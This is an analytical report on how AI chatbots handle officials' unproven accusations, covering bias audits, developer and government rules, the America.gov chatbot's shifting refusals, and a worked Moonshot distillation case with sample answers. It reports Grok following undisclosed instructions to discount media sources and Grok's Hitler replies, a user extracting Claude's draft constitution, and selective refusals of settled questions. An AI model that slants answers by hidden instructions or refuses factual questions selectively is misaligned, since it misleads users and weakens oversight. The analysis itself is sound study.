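The score is an average over PolitiFact's six labels, and a perfect score is 1. Models that reasoned before answering scored only 0.06 higher on average than those that didn't. Web search helped OpenAI's models a great deal but made Google's slightly worse. Models did best when given six summaries from a collection of PolitiFact articles, which a program chose for their similarity to the claim.

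| Model | From memory | With web search | With PolitiFact summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.26 | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.23 | 0.57 | 0.89 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.88 |

DeVerna and colleagues conclude that models can reason well enough but lack the right information. Their experiment supports a narrower conclusion, because every summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict and the matching summary was among the six given to the model 98% of the time. A model could score almost perfectly by finding the right summary and copying its verdict. Web search offered a similar shortcut, since 46% of the search-enabled GPT-4o's answers linked to the PolitiFact article that contained the verdict.

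No fact-checker has a verdict on an accusation that an official made this morning. A curated collection could still help if it held the official's exact words, court records and the outcomes of the official's earlier accusations. The assistant would then have to weigh evidence instead of copying a verdict, and this study didn't test that.

The models also handled missing information badly. They typically chose "Not enough information" for fewer than 10% of claims, often the wrong ones. They rarely needed that answer, because PolitiFact had already rated every claim in the test.

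### Which way do the sources lean?

DeVerna and colleagues also scored the political leaning of the sites that OpenAI's search models cited, from −1 if only Democrats had shared a site on Twitter to +1 if only Republicans had. The citations leaned left, even when PolitiFact's own pages were excluded. These scores describe a site's audience, so they can't show that an article was slanted. Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* adds that NewsGuard rated nearly 99% of the sources as generally credible. The researchers leave open whether the lean came from the models, their search tools or a link between accuracy and political leaning among news sites.

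Advocacy groups have made competing complaints. The Media Research Center, a conservative group, complained that three chatbots had largely ignored a controversy over a Democratic Senate candidate's old Reddit posts when asked for the latest news about him, Fox News reported. On the other side, Pressing Issues' *Biased and Bogus Sources Are Powering AI* cites an analysis of more than 150 websites, which found that sites with a very poor factual record were about 90% open to AI companies' crawlers, the programs that collect web pages. Highly factual outlets were only 50% open, and those on the centre-left imposed the most restrictions. Both complaints could be right, since a chatbot may favour left-leaning newspapers among the pages it can reach and still miss many of the best ones.

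A chatbot's slant may also differ from that of its sources. According to The Star, Forum AI found that biased answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini leaned left, while Grok's leaned mainly right. Yet *Inside AI's election news diet* (Miyazaki and Thompson, 2026) found that Grok relied heavily on *The New York Times* for questions about the 2026 Senate races.

Just Facts, a think tank, wrote 100 multiple-choice questions, some designed to draw out falsehoods common on the left and others to draw out falsehoods common on the right. Issues & Insights' *Artificial Ignorance* gives the results for the paid versions of four chatbots.

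| Chatbot | Correct on falsehoods from the right | Correct on falsehoods from the left |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 94% | 75% |
| Gemini | 91% | 76% |
| Claude | 91% | 81% |
| Grok | 73% | 84% |

Only ChatGPT's gap was statistically significant. Just Facts published its plan before the test, which guards well against choosing the analysis afterwards, but it also wrote the questions and the answer key. If its questions about the left's falsehoods were harder, even an unbiased chatbot would show the same gap. The chatbots did worse on sources than on answers. Only 46% of the 419 sources they listed both existed and supported the answer.

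### Accusations that nobody has settled

Nearly all these audits use claims already settled as true or false. The tests by NewsGuard, NPR and Alyukov and colleagues contain only false ones, so a chatbot that answered "That's false" every time would get a perfect score. ChatGPT's denial that American forces had captured Maduro would have counted as a success if the capture had been a false rumour. PolitiFact's collection and the BBC questions include true claims, which such a chatbot would get wrong. But they contain few if any claims where the right answer is that nobody outside the government can tell whether the claim is true.

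Bakke and Heggelund's *(Fact) Check Your Bias* (2025) hints at what might happen in those cases. They asked a small 2024 model, Llama 3.1 8B, to judge 500 claims. Without retrieved documents, it answered "Not Enough Evidence" for 47% of them. With retrieved documents, the figure fell to 2.4%. Much of that fall was probably justified, because the documents came from fact-checking sites. But a model could treat any set of documents, even copies of one accusation, as enough to decide on.

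Researchers could test assistants on unresolved accusations without waiting to learn whether they are true. Graders would only have to know what was public on the day of the question, which they can establish from dated documents. The researchers would collect accusations as officials made them and save the articles and records available at the time. They would also need to test models soon afterwards, since later training data might reveal what happened.

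The collection should include accusations that public records prove, some that they contradict and some that remain open. If each group made up a third of the collection, a chatbot that called everything unproven would have a recall of 1 and a precision of one third on the open cases, for an F1 of 0.5. It would score zero on the other two groups, so its average F1 across the three groups would be about 0.17. A chatbot that called everything false would get the same poor score.

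Graders should also check whether the answer names the accuser, keeps the original wording and doubts, describes the public evidence correctly and avoids phrases such as "the theft" that assume the accusation is true, because a single verdict would leave out too much. Graders should hold a range of political views and not know which chatbot wrote each answer. For some accusations, the researchers could vary the official, the user's stated politics or the number of copies of an article, as in the experiments on speaker effects.

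The test would have to be larger than most of the audits so far. To measure an error rate of 25% to within five percentage points either way, researchers would need to ask each chatbot about roughly 290 separate accusations. They could then repeat the questions whenever a court ruled or a government published its evidence, to check whether the chatbots' answers reflected the new information.

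## What do developers and governments tell assistants to do?

OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, the maker of Grok, publish some of the instructions that help determine how their assistants handle unproven accusations. The versions released between 2025 and early 2026 include no rule specifically for officials who accuse someone without showing evidence, so the assistants have to work out an answer from more general rules about truth and political balance.

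### OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules

OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how the company wants its models to behave, tells them to be objective by default. They should reason from evidence, explain any strong scientific consensus, and judge other views by how well supported they are. OpenAI also forbids its models to steer users towards an agenda, whether by leaving out relevant facts or by refusing to discuss controversial topics.

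Suppose a minister says that a charity funds terrorists but publishes no evidence. Under these rules, ChatGPT should report the accusation and the charity's denial, and say that the public evidence doesn't settle the matter. But OpenAI doesn't specify whether a minister's word is evidence, or how much weight to give it when the proof is supposedly secret. An answer could therefore comply with the Model Spec whether it treated the minister as a credible source or as an interested party.

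In January 2026, Anthropic published its constitution for Claude, the document it trains the model to follow. Anthropic wants Claude to be accurate and thorough on politically sensitive subjects, to present several perspectives where there is no consensus, and to prefer neutral words to loaded ones. Claude's confidence should also match the evidence. A user extracted an earlier draft from Claude in late 2025, and Anthropic confirmed that it was based on a real document. That draft included a further instruction to match confidence to the evidence even when this conflicts with the position of an official scientific or government body.

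That sentence comes close to a rule for official accusations. Claude shouldn't call the charity guilty just because a ministry did. But a ministry may know things that Claude can't, so Claude could also give the accusation too little weight, and Anthropic doesn't explain how much to allow for that.

Anthropic also tests whether Claude treats the two sides of American politics alike. In November 2025 it described a method that uses 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. Each pair makes the same request from opposite political positions, such as asking for an argument for each party's health policy, and a model grades whether the two answers are equally helpful. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the main grading, including of its own answers. Sonnet 4.5 received 94% and Claude Opus 4.1 received 95%, compared with 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4.

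Equal treatment is the right goal when someone asks for two persuasive essays, but it can be the wrong one for accusations. A model that hedged all accusations equally might do well on a test of equal treatment even if a public indictment supported one party's accusation and no evidence supported the other's.

OpenAI and Anthropic both count unnecessary refusals against a model. OpenAI's tests for political bias, published in October 2025, cover five kinds of bias, including refusing a political question without good reason. But both companies let a business building a product on their models restrict the topics it covers. When that happens, Anthropic wants Claude to tell users what it can't help with, even if it can't say why, so they can look elsewhere.

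### Grok and distrust of the media

xAI's instructions for Grok dealt more directly with whom to believe, and they changed several times in 2025. In February, users found an instruction to ignore sources that said Donald Trump or Elon Musk, who controls xAI, spread misinformation. An xAI executive blamed an employee who had added it without approval, and the company removed it. The instruction would have made Grok discount any accusation of this kind against two named people, however good the evidence.

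In May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers about unrelated subjects. xAI blamed another unauthorised change and started publishing Grok's system prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub. One of the first prompts it published included an instruction not to "blindly defer to mainstream authority or media". A minister is a mainstream authority, so this would at least have encouraged Grok to question the basis for the accusation against the charity.

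The version xAI posted in July was more one-sided. It told Grok to look for sources representing all parties when analysing current events, but also to assume that "subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased", without needing to mention this to the user. It included no similar warning about governments. If a minister accuses the charity on X and a newspaper's analyst calls the accusation implausible, the instruction tells Grok to assume that the analyst's view is biased, but not the minister's.

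The word "subjective" limits the harm from xAI's instruction to Grok, because a reporter who writes that the minister published no evidence is stating a fact. Many outlets do have biases, but xAI told Grok to discount a whole category of speakers without looking at any outlet's record, which is unjustified ad hominem discounting. Users can't correct for it if Grok never mentions it.

Publishing the prompts let outsiders notice the July change almost at once. They also saw xAI delete a line telling Grok not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims, after Grok praised Hitler in replies on X. xAI later attributed those replies to old instructions that a software update had reactivated, so Grok had been following instructions that were not in the published prompt.

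### What the US government asks of companies that sell it AI

The American government influences assistants partly by deciding which ones to buy. In July 2025, President Trump signed *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), an executive order that requires agencies to buy only language models developed under two "Unbiased AI Principles".

The first principle, truth-seeking, requires models to answer factual questions truthfully and to acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is "incomplete or contradictory". The second, ideological neutrality, bars developers from deliberately building partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. A company can meet that last condition by disclosing its system prompt. The order covers purchases by federal agencies, so it doesn't regulate what ChatGPT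 or Claude tells the public.

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees how agencies carry out the president's policies, turned the order into contract requirements in December 2025. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) requires agencies to ask each vendor for a policy on acceptable use, a summary of how the model or system works, guidance for users, and a way for users to report answers that break the principles.

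An agency that wants more may ask for the system prompt, the kinds of output that filters block, and the results of tests for political bias. It may also ask how the model responds when reliable information is missing or contradictory, as it is after an unproven accusation. If a vendor refuses to fix a violation, the agency can end the contract, and the executive order makes the vendor pay for removing the system. OMB's guidance expires after two years unless its director extends it.

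Hickok (2026) criticised OMB for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for not scrutinising existing contracts closely enough. Contractors complained that the rules demanded too much. One industry coalition objected that firms reselling other companies' models can't "guarantee model neutrality" (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*).

The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's buying, softened its contract terms after such complaints. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that the clause, mandatory from 19 October 2026, drops a proposed ban on embedding "partisan or ideological judgments". Contractors must instead make "reasonable efforts" to have the model prioritize accuracy, and the model must acknowledge uncertainty. But the government may test a model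 for "unsolicited ideological content". That term troubled a lawyer at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, because people disagree about what is ideological. The government may also suspend the model at any time, whereas the June draft allowed suspension only until the vendor had fixed a performance problem.

None of these three texts mentions contradicting an official. Read plainly, though, the truth-seeking principle protects a model that contradicts one when the record is clear, since a model can't answer truthfully about the 2020 election and also agree with Trump that he won it. The principle also supports telling a user that a minister has published no proof.

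In practice, though, the administration that an answer may embarrass employs the people who judge whether the answer is ideological. In *'Hallelujah'* (Will 2026), Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology called the final clause much less open to political abuse than earlier drafts, but said it still left "a little bit of room" for an official to pressure a vendor. Even without pressure, a vendor might make its model decline political questions to avoid trouble. Users would have no remedy under the executive order, which gives nobody a right to sue the government.

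### What happened at America.gov

On 29 September 2026, Trump launched America.gov, a website where people can ask a chatbot about federal services. According to *Watch Trump's new chatbot debunk his lies* (Legum, 2026), Airbnb co-founder Joe Gebbia led its development, with help from Google's Gemini and from Grok. The chatbot bases its answers on official government sources.

Within hours, reporters found that those sources contradicted the president. The chatbot said Joe Biden won in 2020 and cited the National Archives' count of 306 electoral votes to 232 (Katz, 2026, *Trump's New AI Website Says Biden Won 2020 Election*). It also attributed recent global warming largely to human emissions and said the Constitution bars anyone from being elected president more than twice (Weissert, 2026, *Trump's new AI website America.gov said Biden won 2020*). It gave CNN's fact-checker Daniel Dale corrections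 on grocery prices, Trump's claim of $21 trillion in investment and South Korea's payments for American troops.

Weissert reports that while Trump was still speaking at the launch, the chatbot started to reply that it couldn't answer "political questions" about the election, Trump's impeachments or his criminal convictions.

On 30 September, reporters got inconsistent answers from the chatbot. *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020* (Lotz, 2026) gives the fullest account. An AFP story that The Straits Times ran as *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026) reports further tests, as does Raw Story's *Trump chatbot reprogrammed to stop contradicting his lies* (2026), which relays Dale's findings.

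| Who asked on 30 September | Subject | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Lotz, around 9:15 am | 2020 election, Capitol attack, Barack Obama's birthplace | Declined |
| A colleague of hers in Arkansas | 2020 election | Biden won |
| Dale, by mid-morning | 2020 election, inflation | Declined |
| AFP, at an unstated time | Fraud in the 2020 election | Declined |
| AFP, at an unstated time | Whether inflation under Biden was the worst ever | "No", citing official price data |
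| Lotz, that afternoon | The same three subjects as in the morning | Answered, as at the launch |

Dale was refused an answer about inflation too, which makes it less likely that somebody had blocked questions about the election and forgotten those about inflation, as AFP's two results might suggest. AFP and Dale may have asked at different times or worded their questions differently. Lotz's colleagues in Florida found that rewording the election question sometimes changed the response.

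AFP couldn't establish whether the administration had altered any settings. The White House said only that the site "will continue to be updated" to provide accurate and reliable federal information. Raw Story's *White House says new AI chatbot will be 'updated'* (2026) reports that an unnamed official had told Dale something similar on launch day, adding that the president and his administration "have been clear about issues surrounding the 2020 election". Neither the White House nor the official confirmed or denied a change in these statements. GSA didn't immediately answer Lotz's questions about the chatbot's guardrails, and the chatbot told her it couldn't share its internal instructions.

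David Nesting, a former federal technology official, gave Lotz several innocent explanations for the changes. A question may be so close to the model's cutoff for political content that the outcome depends on chance. Gemini and Grok may also handle it differently, or the site may be reusing a stored answer, which it can do for up to two hours. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs an AI evaluation foundation, agreed that chance could explain the changes but said the guardrails might also be aligning the answers with what the president or his party wants.

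Random variation explains Wednesday's mixture of answers better than it explains launch day, when the chatbot answered several news organisations and then began refusing questions on three sensitive subjects at once. Somebody probably changed an instruction or a filter. But that person could have worked for the White House, GSA or a contractor, and may only have wanted to keep a website about federal services out of politics. The answers returned on Wednesday afternoon, possibly because somebody reversed the change or because it never reached every user.

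The claim that the White House silenced the chatbot is itself an accusation without public proof, made against officials. Some journalists were careful with it. Dale wrote that the administration "appears to have changed" the chatbot. But the headline on Weissert's story in *Fortune* stated as fact that the White House made the chatbot stop answering, although the story described only the change in the chatbot's answers. An assistant that repeated the headline would endorse a claim that nobody has established, but dismissing the claim as media bias would ignore the suspicious timing.

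Little more has emerged about the refusals. On 20 October, at a Google conference for government customers, a Google executive praised the company's part in America.gov, and GSA's administrator, Ed Forst, called the site his "moonshot". *Google launches Gemini for government services as new 'agentic solution'* (Will, 2026) reports no explanation of the refusals from either of them. A log of past instructions would probably settle the matter, but the government hasn't released one.

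### Should an assistant judge, attribute or decline?

America.gov's chatbot at first checked the president's claims against official records. The main advantage of that policy is that users get an answer they can verify. The National Archives recorded the electoral votes long before the chatbot existed, and statisticians didn't compile the price data to answer a question about Trump. An answer based on these records is hard to dismiss as a technology company's opinion, particularly when it appears on the president's own website.

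Official records work less well for accusations. A chatbot limited to government pages could cite an agency's press release as proof of the agency's own charge, and it couldn't retrieve a denial from the accused company's website. Adding court records would help, but many accusations never reach a court.

Official sources can also disagree. America.gov's answer to AP identified the Pentagon as the headquarters of the Department of Defense, while OMB's guidance uses Trump's preferred name, the Department of War. Whoever controls the government can rewrite many of its web pages, and a chatbot that relies on them will then change its answers even if no one edits its instructions. A private developer can use a wider range of sources but must decide which ones to trust, as xAI did.

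Attributing the claim and staying neutral is the best policy when nobody outside the government can check the accusation. The assistant can be accurate without knowing who is right, and users can confirm that the official said it. This policy also gives the assistant's operator less power, because the operator doesn't decide which side is right.

Neutrality creates false balance when a record exists. "Trump says he won in 2020, while the National Archives lists Biden as the winner" is accurate, but it treats a completed count as one side of an argument. Journalists have argued for years about how far to go beyond quoting both sides. An operator can also apply neutrality selectively, by attributing accusations against its friends and stating accusations against its opponents as fact. Each answer might look reasonable, and the slant would show only when someone compared many of them.

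The case for declining is stronger than the reaction to America.gov suggests. People visit the site for help with passports and benefits, and many would distrust a government chatbot that ruled on political disputes. Its errors would also carry the state's authority and could harm someone an official has wrongly accused. Lotz reports that from early 2027 people will be able to use the site for tasks such as enrolling in Medicare, the public health insurance program for older Americans. Limiting what the chatbot discusses could help people of every party feel comfortable using the site for such tasks. Google made a similar choice in 2024, when it restricted Gemini's answers about elections.

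But when an assistant refuses to say whether a charity funds terrorists, the person asking is left with only the accusation. Some people may also take the refusal as a sign that the answer is in doubt. That is bad for a wrongly accused charity, and worse when the answer is settled, such as who won an election. The chatbot's phrase "political commentary" made that impression more likely, because the official count of electoral votes isn't commentary.

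Selective refusal is the most serious danger because it can mislead people without saying anything false. Suppose a president makes 100 claims that public records can settle, and 60 of them are true. If a chatbot confirms those 60 and declines to assess the other 40, saying they are too political, every assessment it gives will be accurate, but its users will never see it find the president wrong.

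Outsiders can test for this without seeing the instructions by giving a chatbot many claims on the same subjects, some that records support and some that records contradict, and comparing how often it declines each kind. A limit on topics should produce similar rates for both. A much higher rate for the president's false claims would suggest that something is protecting the president, although it wouldn't show who put it there. Testers would need to repeat each question over several days and from different places, because the America.gov answers varied with time, wording and user.

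An assistant can handle different claims differently. It can state what a public record settles, attribute claims that remain open, and decline only where its operator has announced a limit that applies to every party. When it declines, it can still direct the user to sources. America.gov could have declined to discuss the election and still linked to the National Archives' results. For an unproven accusation, it could link to the official's full statement and any court record, and tell the user that it doesn't assess such claims.

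Any of these policies is easier to trust when users can see the rule behind it. Because xAI published its prompts, outsiders were able to object to its instruction about the media soon after it appeared, while users of America.gov could only compare screenshots. Federal agencies can already ask vendors for system prompts, and they could publish the ones they use for public chatbots, along with a dated list of changes. An administration could still order its chatbot to avoid a subject, but it would have to do so openly.

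## How should an assistant have reported the accusation against Moonshot AI?

In a post on X on 22 July 2026, six days after Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, Michael Kratsios accused the company of copying Claude Fable 5. An assistant that was asked about it that evening could have found his post, the first replies and both models' release dates. It could also have found news pages that misstated his accusation.

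### What Kratsios accused Moonshot of

Kratsios wrote that the White House had "information" that Moonshot distilled Fable to develop K3. He also said the company had obtained Nvidia's GB300 chips, which the United States bars from sale to Chinese firms. His post made at least five claims, and he was less sure of the last one.

| Claim | How Kratsios put it | Records that could settle it |
|---|---|---|
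| Moonshot distilled Fable to develop K3 | "We have information" | Anthropic's account logs, K3's training data |
| It built a platform that switched between access methods to avoid detection | As fact | The platform's code, a witness |
| It acquired servers with GB300 chips | As fact | Invoices, serial numbers |
| It used GB300s in Thailand | As fact | A data centre's contracts and usage records |
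| It used these chips to train its models | "Likely" | Moonshot's training logs |

Chow reported that Kratsios showed no evidence for the first claim, and CyberScoop's *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable* noted that he didn't explain how the government knew. News reports of the post don't describe any invoices or contracts for the chips either.

Several experts quoted by Shen pointed out that nobody holds copyright in an AI model's output, so Moonshot could have broken Anthropic's terms of service without legally committing theft. On the chip claims, Stan (2026), a reporter at The Next Web, wrote that American officials had been examining whether companies used a loophole to ship advanced chips to Chinese subsidiaries abroad. Moonshot could therefore have used GB300s in Thailand without anyone having clearly broken the law.

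News sites made the accusation stronger as they retold it. Kratsios said that Moonshot had likely used the chips to train "its AI models", without naming K3. The web title of Stan's story was "White House: Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3", which named K3 and dropped "likely". ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026) carried much of the same text but cut "White House" from the headline, which then stated one official's claim as fact.

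The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a database of AI incidents with AI-written summaries. OECD's *US Accuses China's Moonshot AI of Stealing Anthropic Model* (2026) correctly attributes the accusation to the American government at the start of its summary. The next sentence, "These actions constitute intellectual property theft and breach of legal restrictions", has no attribution.

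Other changes were smaller. SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI* (2026) quotes Kratsios's word "information" accurately but later says the White House claims to have "evidence". The News International's *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology* (2026) changes "information" to "intelligence" and attributes the Chinese embassy's denial to the "Chinese military". An assistant that summarised these pages without opening the original post could have repeated any of these mistakes.

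### Who replied, and to which claim

Reuters published at least two versions of its story that day. In the earlier one, Chiacu reported that neither Moonshot nor the Chinese embassy in Washington had immediately responded. A later version, which The Standard ran as *US accuses China's Moonshot of stealing from Anthropic's Fable*, quoted an embassy spokesperson who called the accusation "entirely unfounded". An assistant that used only the earlier version would have left out China's denial.

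Moonshot still hadn't commented. The next day one of its employees, Randy Xian, joked on X that the company must have trained a new frontier model "in JUST 15 DAYS", since Fable went public on 1 July and K3 launched on 15 July. An assistant can fairly quote this as an employee's argument but shouldn't present it as Moonshot's official reply.

Anthropic's head of public policy, Sarah Heck, thanked Kratsios for speaking out and called illicit distillation "IP theft and industrial espionage". But in the posts that Reuters and SiliconANGLE quote, she didn't say what Anthropic knew about K3. Anthropic did give figures in February, when it accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of extracting Claude's abilities. According to Fortune (2026), it counted over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Those figures make the accusation about K3 more plausible, but they don't show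 that it is true, because they cover all three companies together and predate Fable.

Heck also wrote that Anthropic was working with the government to stop distillation by Chinese firms. The White House's "information" may therefore have come from Anthropic, in which case Heck's support wouldn't be independent corroboration. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports similar claims by Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Trade Representative Jamieson Greer and Jacob Helberg at the State Department, and the same caution applies to them. OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman was more careful. He said it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had learned from OpenAI's GPT systems, which is a different question from whether K3 learned from Fable.

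SiliconANGLE describes Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, as doubting that Moonshot could have copied Fable "so quickly", but its quotes from him are about how much distillation helps. Lambert said that distillation was having less and less impact as Chinese models approached the frontier and their developers relied more on reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error. If distillation were enough, he argued, everyone could easily catch up with K3 by training on its outputs. His argument is a good reason to doubt that Fable accounts for most of K3's ability, but Moonshot could still have distilled Fable and gained little from it.

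Nvidia also disagreed with the White House, but about policy. Stan reported that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wanted the United States to embrace Chinese AI instead of banning it. Nvidia didn't respond to a request for comment on the chip claims, so an assistant would have been wrong to say that the company disputed the accusation.

China gave its fullest reply on 27 July, in the Chinese Ministry of Commerce's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026, translated). The ministry said that the American accusations "lack any actual evidence" and that the two countries' models were released too close together. It also said that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, but this charge of hypocrisy has no bearing on what Moonshot did.

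### Was there enough time to copy Fable?

Braden Hancock, a researcher at the Laude Institute, argued, like Xian, that Moonshot hadn't had enough time. SiliconANGLE quotes him as saying that Fable had "only been publicly available since July 1st" and that nobody could distil that much data, train a model and release it in two weeks. Anyone can check this argument, so an assistant should test it as strictly as the accusation.

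The starting date is wrong. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, reported that Fable's public release began on 9 June. The American government restricted the model on 12 June, and Anthropic withdrew it for everyone. According to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's advanced Mythos and Fable models*, the government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, and Anthropic said it would restore access the next day. Fable returned on 1 July.

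Sources also differ on K3's launch date. Xian gave 15 July, Reuters gave 17 July, and the Georgetown University centre that translated the Chinese statement gave 16 July. If K3 launched on 16 July, Moonshot had 37 days from Fable's first release, and the public could use Fable for about 18 of them.

Moonshot couldn't have collected data from Fable and trained the whole of K3 on it in that time. Developers usually spend months on the main training of a model this large, so most of that work must have begun before 9 June. But Kratsios said that Moonshot had distilled Fable "for the development of" K3, which could refer to a short stage near the end of training. Developers do use other models' outputs that way. Fortune (2026) reported that the American company Thinking Machines used an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2.5, to generate data for the later stages of training its own model.

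Eighteen days could also be enough to collect a lot of data. CyberScoop reports that Anthropic accused Alibaba, another Chinese company, of running 28.8 million exchanges with Claude in six weeks, or about 690,000 a day. At that rate, Moonshot could have collected roughly 12 million exchanges in 18 days. Even the three days in June would have yielded about 2 million, which Moonshot could have trained on while Fable was unavailable. However, Anthropic's accusation is unproven and concerns a different company.

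Other facts support Hancock. Data collected in mid-July would have come too late to be much use, because Moonshot had to train the model, test it and prepare the launch. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) also reported on launch day that developers had already compared K3 with American models in blind tests, so the model was working before its launch.

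The timing makes it unlikely that Fable accounts for most of K3's ability. But it doesn't rule out that Moonshot used some of Fable's outputs late in training, which would be enough to make Kratsios's main claim true. An assistant that treated the timing argument as decisive would have cleared Moonshot based on a wrong date.

### What did later evidence add?

On 23 July, American and British government institutes published a joint test of K3's skills in cyberattack and defence. Axios reports that K3 did significantly worse than other frontier models. This result is almost no evidence either way about whether Moonshot copied Fable. The State Department wrote in April that distilled models match the originals on some tests without matching their full performance, but a model that Moonshot built without Fable could have the same weakness.

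The joint advisory of 8 September accused six companies, including Moonshot. It supports the broader claim that Moonshot distils American models, provided the agencies learned this independently of the White House. It didn't include logs that outsiders could use to check whether Fable's outputs went into K3.

Reuters published *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* on 17 November, after reviewing more than 300 documents. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that distillation was one of several reasons for the developers' progress, while an American official said Washington considered it the main reason. This reporting matters more than another official's statement because Reuters examined documents itself. But even strong evidence that Chinese developers often distil American models would make it more likely that Moonshot distilled Fable, but would not prove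 it.

On 3 December, Jensen Huang testified to the Senate that he now believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips, according to *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026), from PBS News. His admission deserves some weight because it could lead to tighter controls on Nvidia's sales. It makes the claim about GB300 servers somewhat more plausible, though it doesn't show that Moonshot had any. It has no bearing on distillation, which requires access to Claude but no particular chip.

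### A procedure for answering

These steps would have prevented the mistakes described above, and they work for other accusations too.

1. Find the original statement and split it into separate claims. Keep the official's own doubts with the claim they belong to, such as the "likely" that Kratsios attached to the purpose of the chips.
2. Attribute every claim that nobody has publicly established, all the way through the answer.
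3. Say what the official has shown. Here, "he published no evidence" is accurate.
4. Look for independent evidence on both sides and check it equally strictly. Fable's launch on 9 June weakens the defence, and its long absence weakens the accusation.
5. Include the reply and say who gave it. The embassy denied the accusation on 22 July, but Moonshot didn't comment.
6. Mention what each side stands to gain, or leave everyone's interests out.
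7. Say how likely each claim is, and why, with a number only if there is a basis for one.
8. Say what would settle the question.
9. Give the date, and in the first days the time of day as well.

The sixth step takes some care because nearly everyone who commented had an interest in the outcome. The White House wants to slow China's progress in AI and was considering sanctions. Anthropic charged $50 per million output tokens for Fable and Moonshot charged $15 for K3, so sanctions could protect Anthropic from a cheaper competitor. Moonshot had a valuation of over $20 billion to protect. Nvidia wants to sell chips, and Lambert's employer publishes open models of its own. An assistant that mentioned only Anthropic's prices, or only Moonshot's valuation, would bias its user towards one side.

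One interest is harder to interpret, because Kratsios was defending a company his own government had recently fought. The Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic in February, and Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, described a "fragile truce" between the company and the administration. An accusation that helps a recent opponent may seem more credible, but this one also served the administration's policy on China. An assistant should leave these details out of a short answer.

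The eighth step depends on the claim. Anthropic's logs could show that accounts linked to Moonshot had used Fable heavily before K3 came out, but only Moonshot's training records could show that the outputs went into K3. Moonshot planned to let anyone download K3, and *US accuses China's Moonshot AI of distilling Anthropic Fable* (The News International, 2026) gave 27 July as the expected date. Researchers could then look for traces of Claude in K3's answers. But K3 might write like Claude because Moonshot trained it on an earlier Claude model's outputs or on web pages that quote Claude, so researchers would need to find traces that only Fable leaves.

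### Sample answers

Suppose someone asked "Did Moonshot copy Claude Fable?" on the evening of 22 July. A credulous assistant might have answered:

> Yes. Moonshot stole Anthropic's technology by building a secret platform to copy Claude Fable. It also used smuggled Nvidia chips in Thailand to train Kimi K3, and several senior US officials have confirmed the theft.

This answer endorses everything that Kratsios alleged and adds to it. He didn't say in the passages quoted that anyone had smuggled the chips or that Moonshot had used them for K3. The other officials repeated the accusation, which isn't the same as confirming it. A dismissive assistant might have answered:

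> No. Fable has only been available since 1 July, so Moonshot had no time to copy it. The White House says this sort of thing whenever China catches up, and there is no evidence.

The date is wrong, and the conclusion wouldn't follow even if it were right. The remark about the White House replaces an examination of the accusation, and the last phrase turns "he showed no evidence" into "none exists". Both answers are short, confident and easy to read, which makes them tempting. A better answer would have been:

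> This is unproven. White House adviser Michael Kratsios said today that the government has "information" that Moonshot distilled Anthropic's Fable to develop Kimi K3, but he published no evidence. The Chinese embassy in Washington called the accusation "entirely unfounded", and Moonshot did not immediately respond to Reuters.
>
> Moonshot may have used some of Fable's outputs. Anthropic, which competes with it, accused it of similar copying in February. But Fable probably doesn't account for most of K3's ability, because the public could use it for only about 18 days before K3 came out. Anthropic's account logs and Moonshot's training records could settle the question. (Evening of 22 July 2026)

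This answer gives one estimate for the claim that Moonshot used some of Fable's outputs and another for the claim that Fable made K3 good, because readers easily confuse the two. In a real product, the answer would also link to Kratsios's post and to the reports of both release dates.

On 8 September, after the advisory, the answer should have changed only a little:

> This is still unproven. Three US security agencies today accused Moonshot and five other Chinese companies of distilling American AI models on a large scale. They released no logs that outsiders could check, and they may be relying on the same information that the White House had in July.
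>
> If they investigated separately, it is now somewhat more likely that Moonshot trains its models on American ones. But there is still no public proof that it used Fable for Kimi K3. China's commerce ministry has rejected the July accusation, saying it lacks evidence. (8 September 2026)

By 17 November there was more to report about Chinese developers in general:

> Nobody has publicly proved that Moonshot used Fable for Kimi K3, but there is now better evidence that Chinese developers train their models on American ones. Reuters reported this today after reviewing more than 300 documents.
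>
> People familiar with those developers told Reuters that this is one of several reasons for their progress. The White House showed no evidence when it accused Moonshot in July, and China denies the accusation. (17 November 2026)

In all three answers, the accusation about K3 remains unproven, although the accusers and reporters had written much more by November. An assistant that became more confident with each new article would probably have been saying "yes" by then. The assistant should also make clear to the user what changed. For someone who asked in July and came back in November, the most helpful opening would be that the Reuters review is new and the question about K3 is still open.

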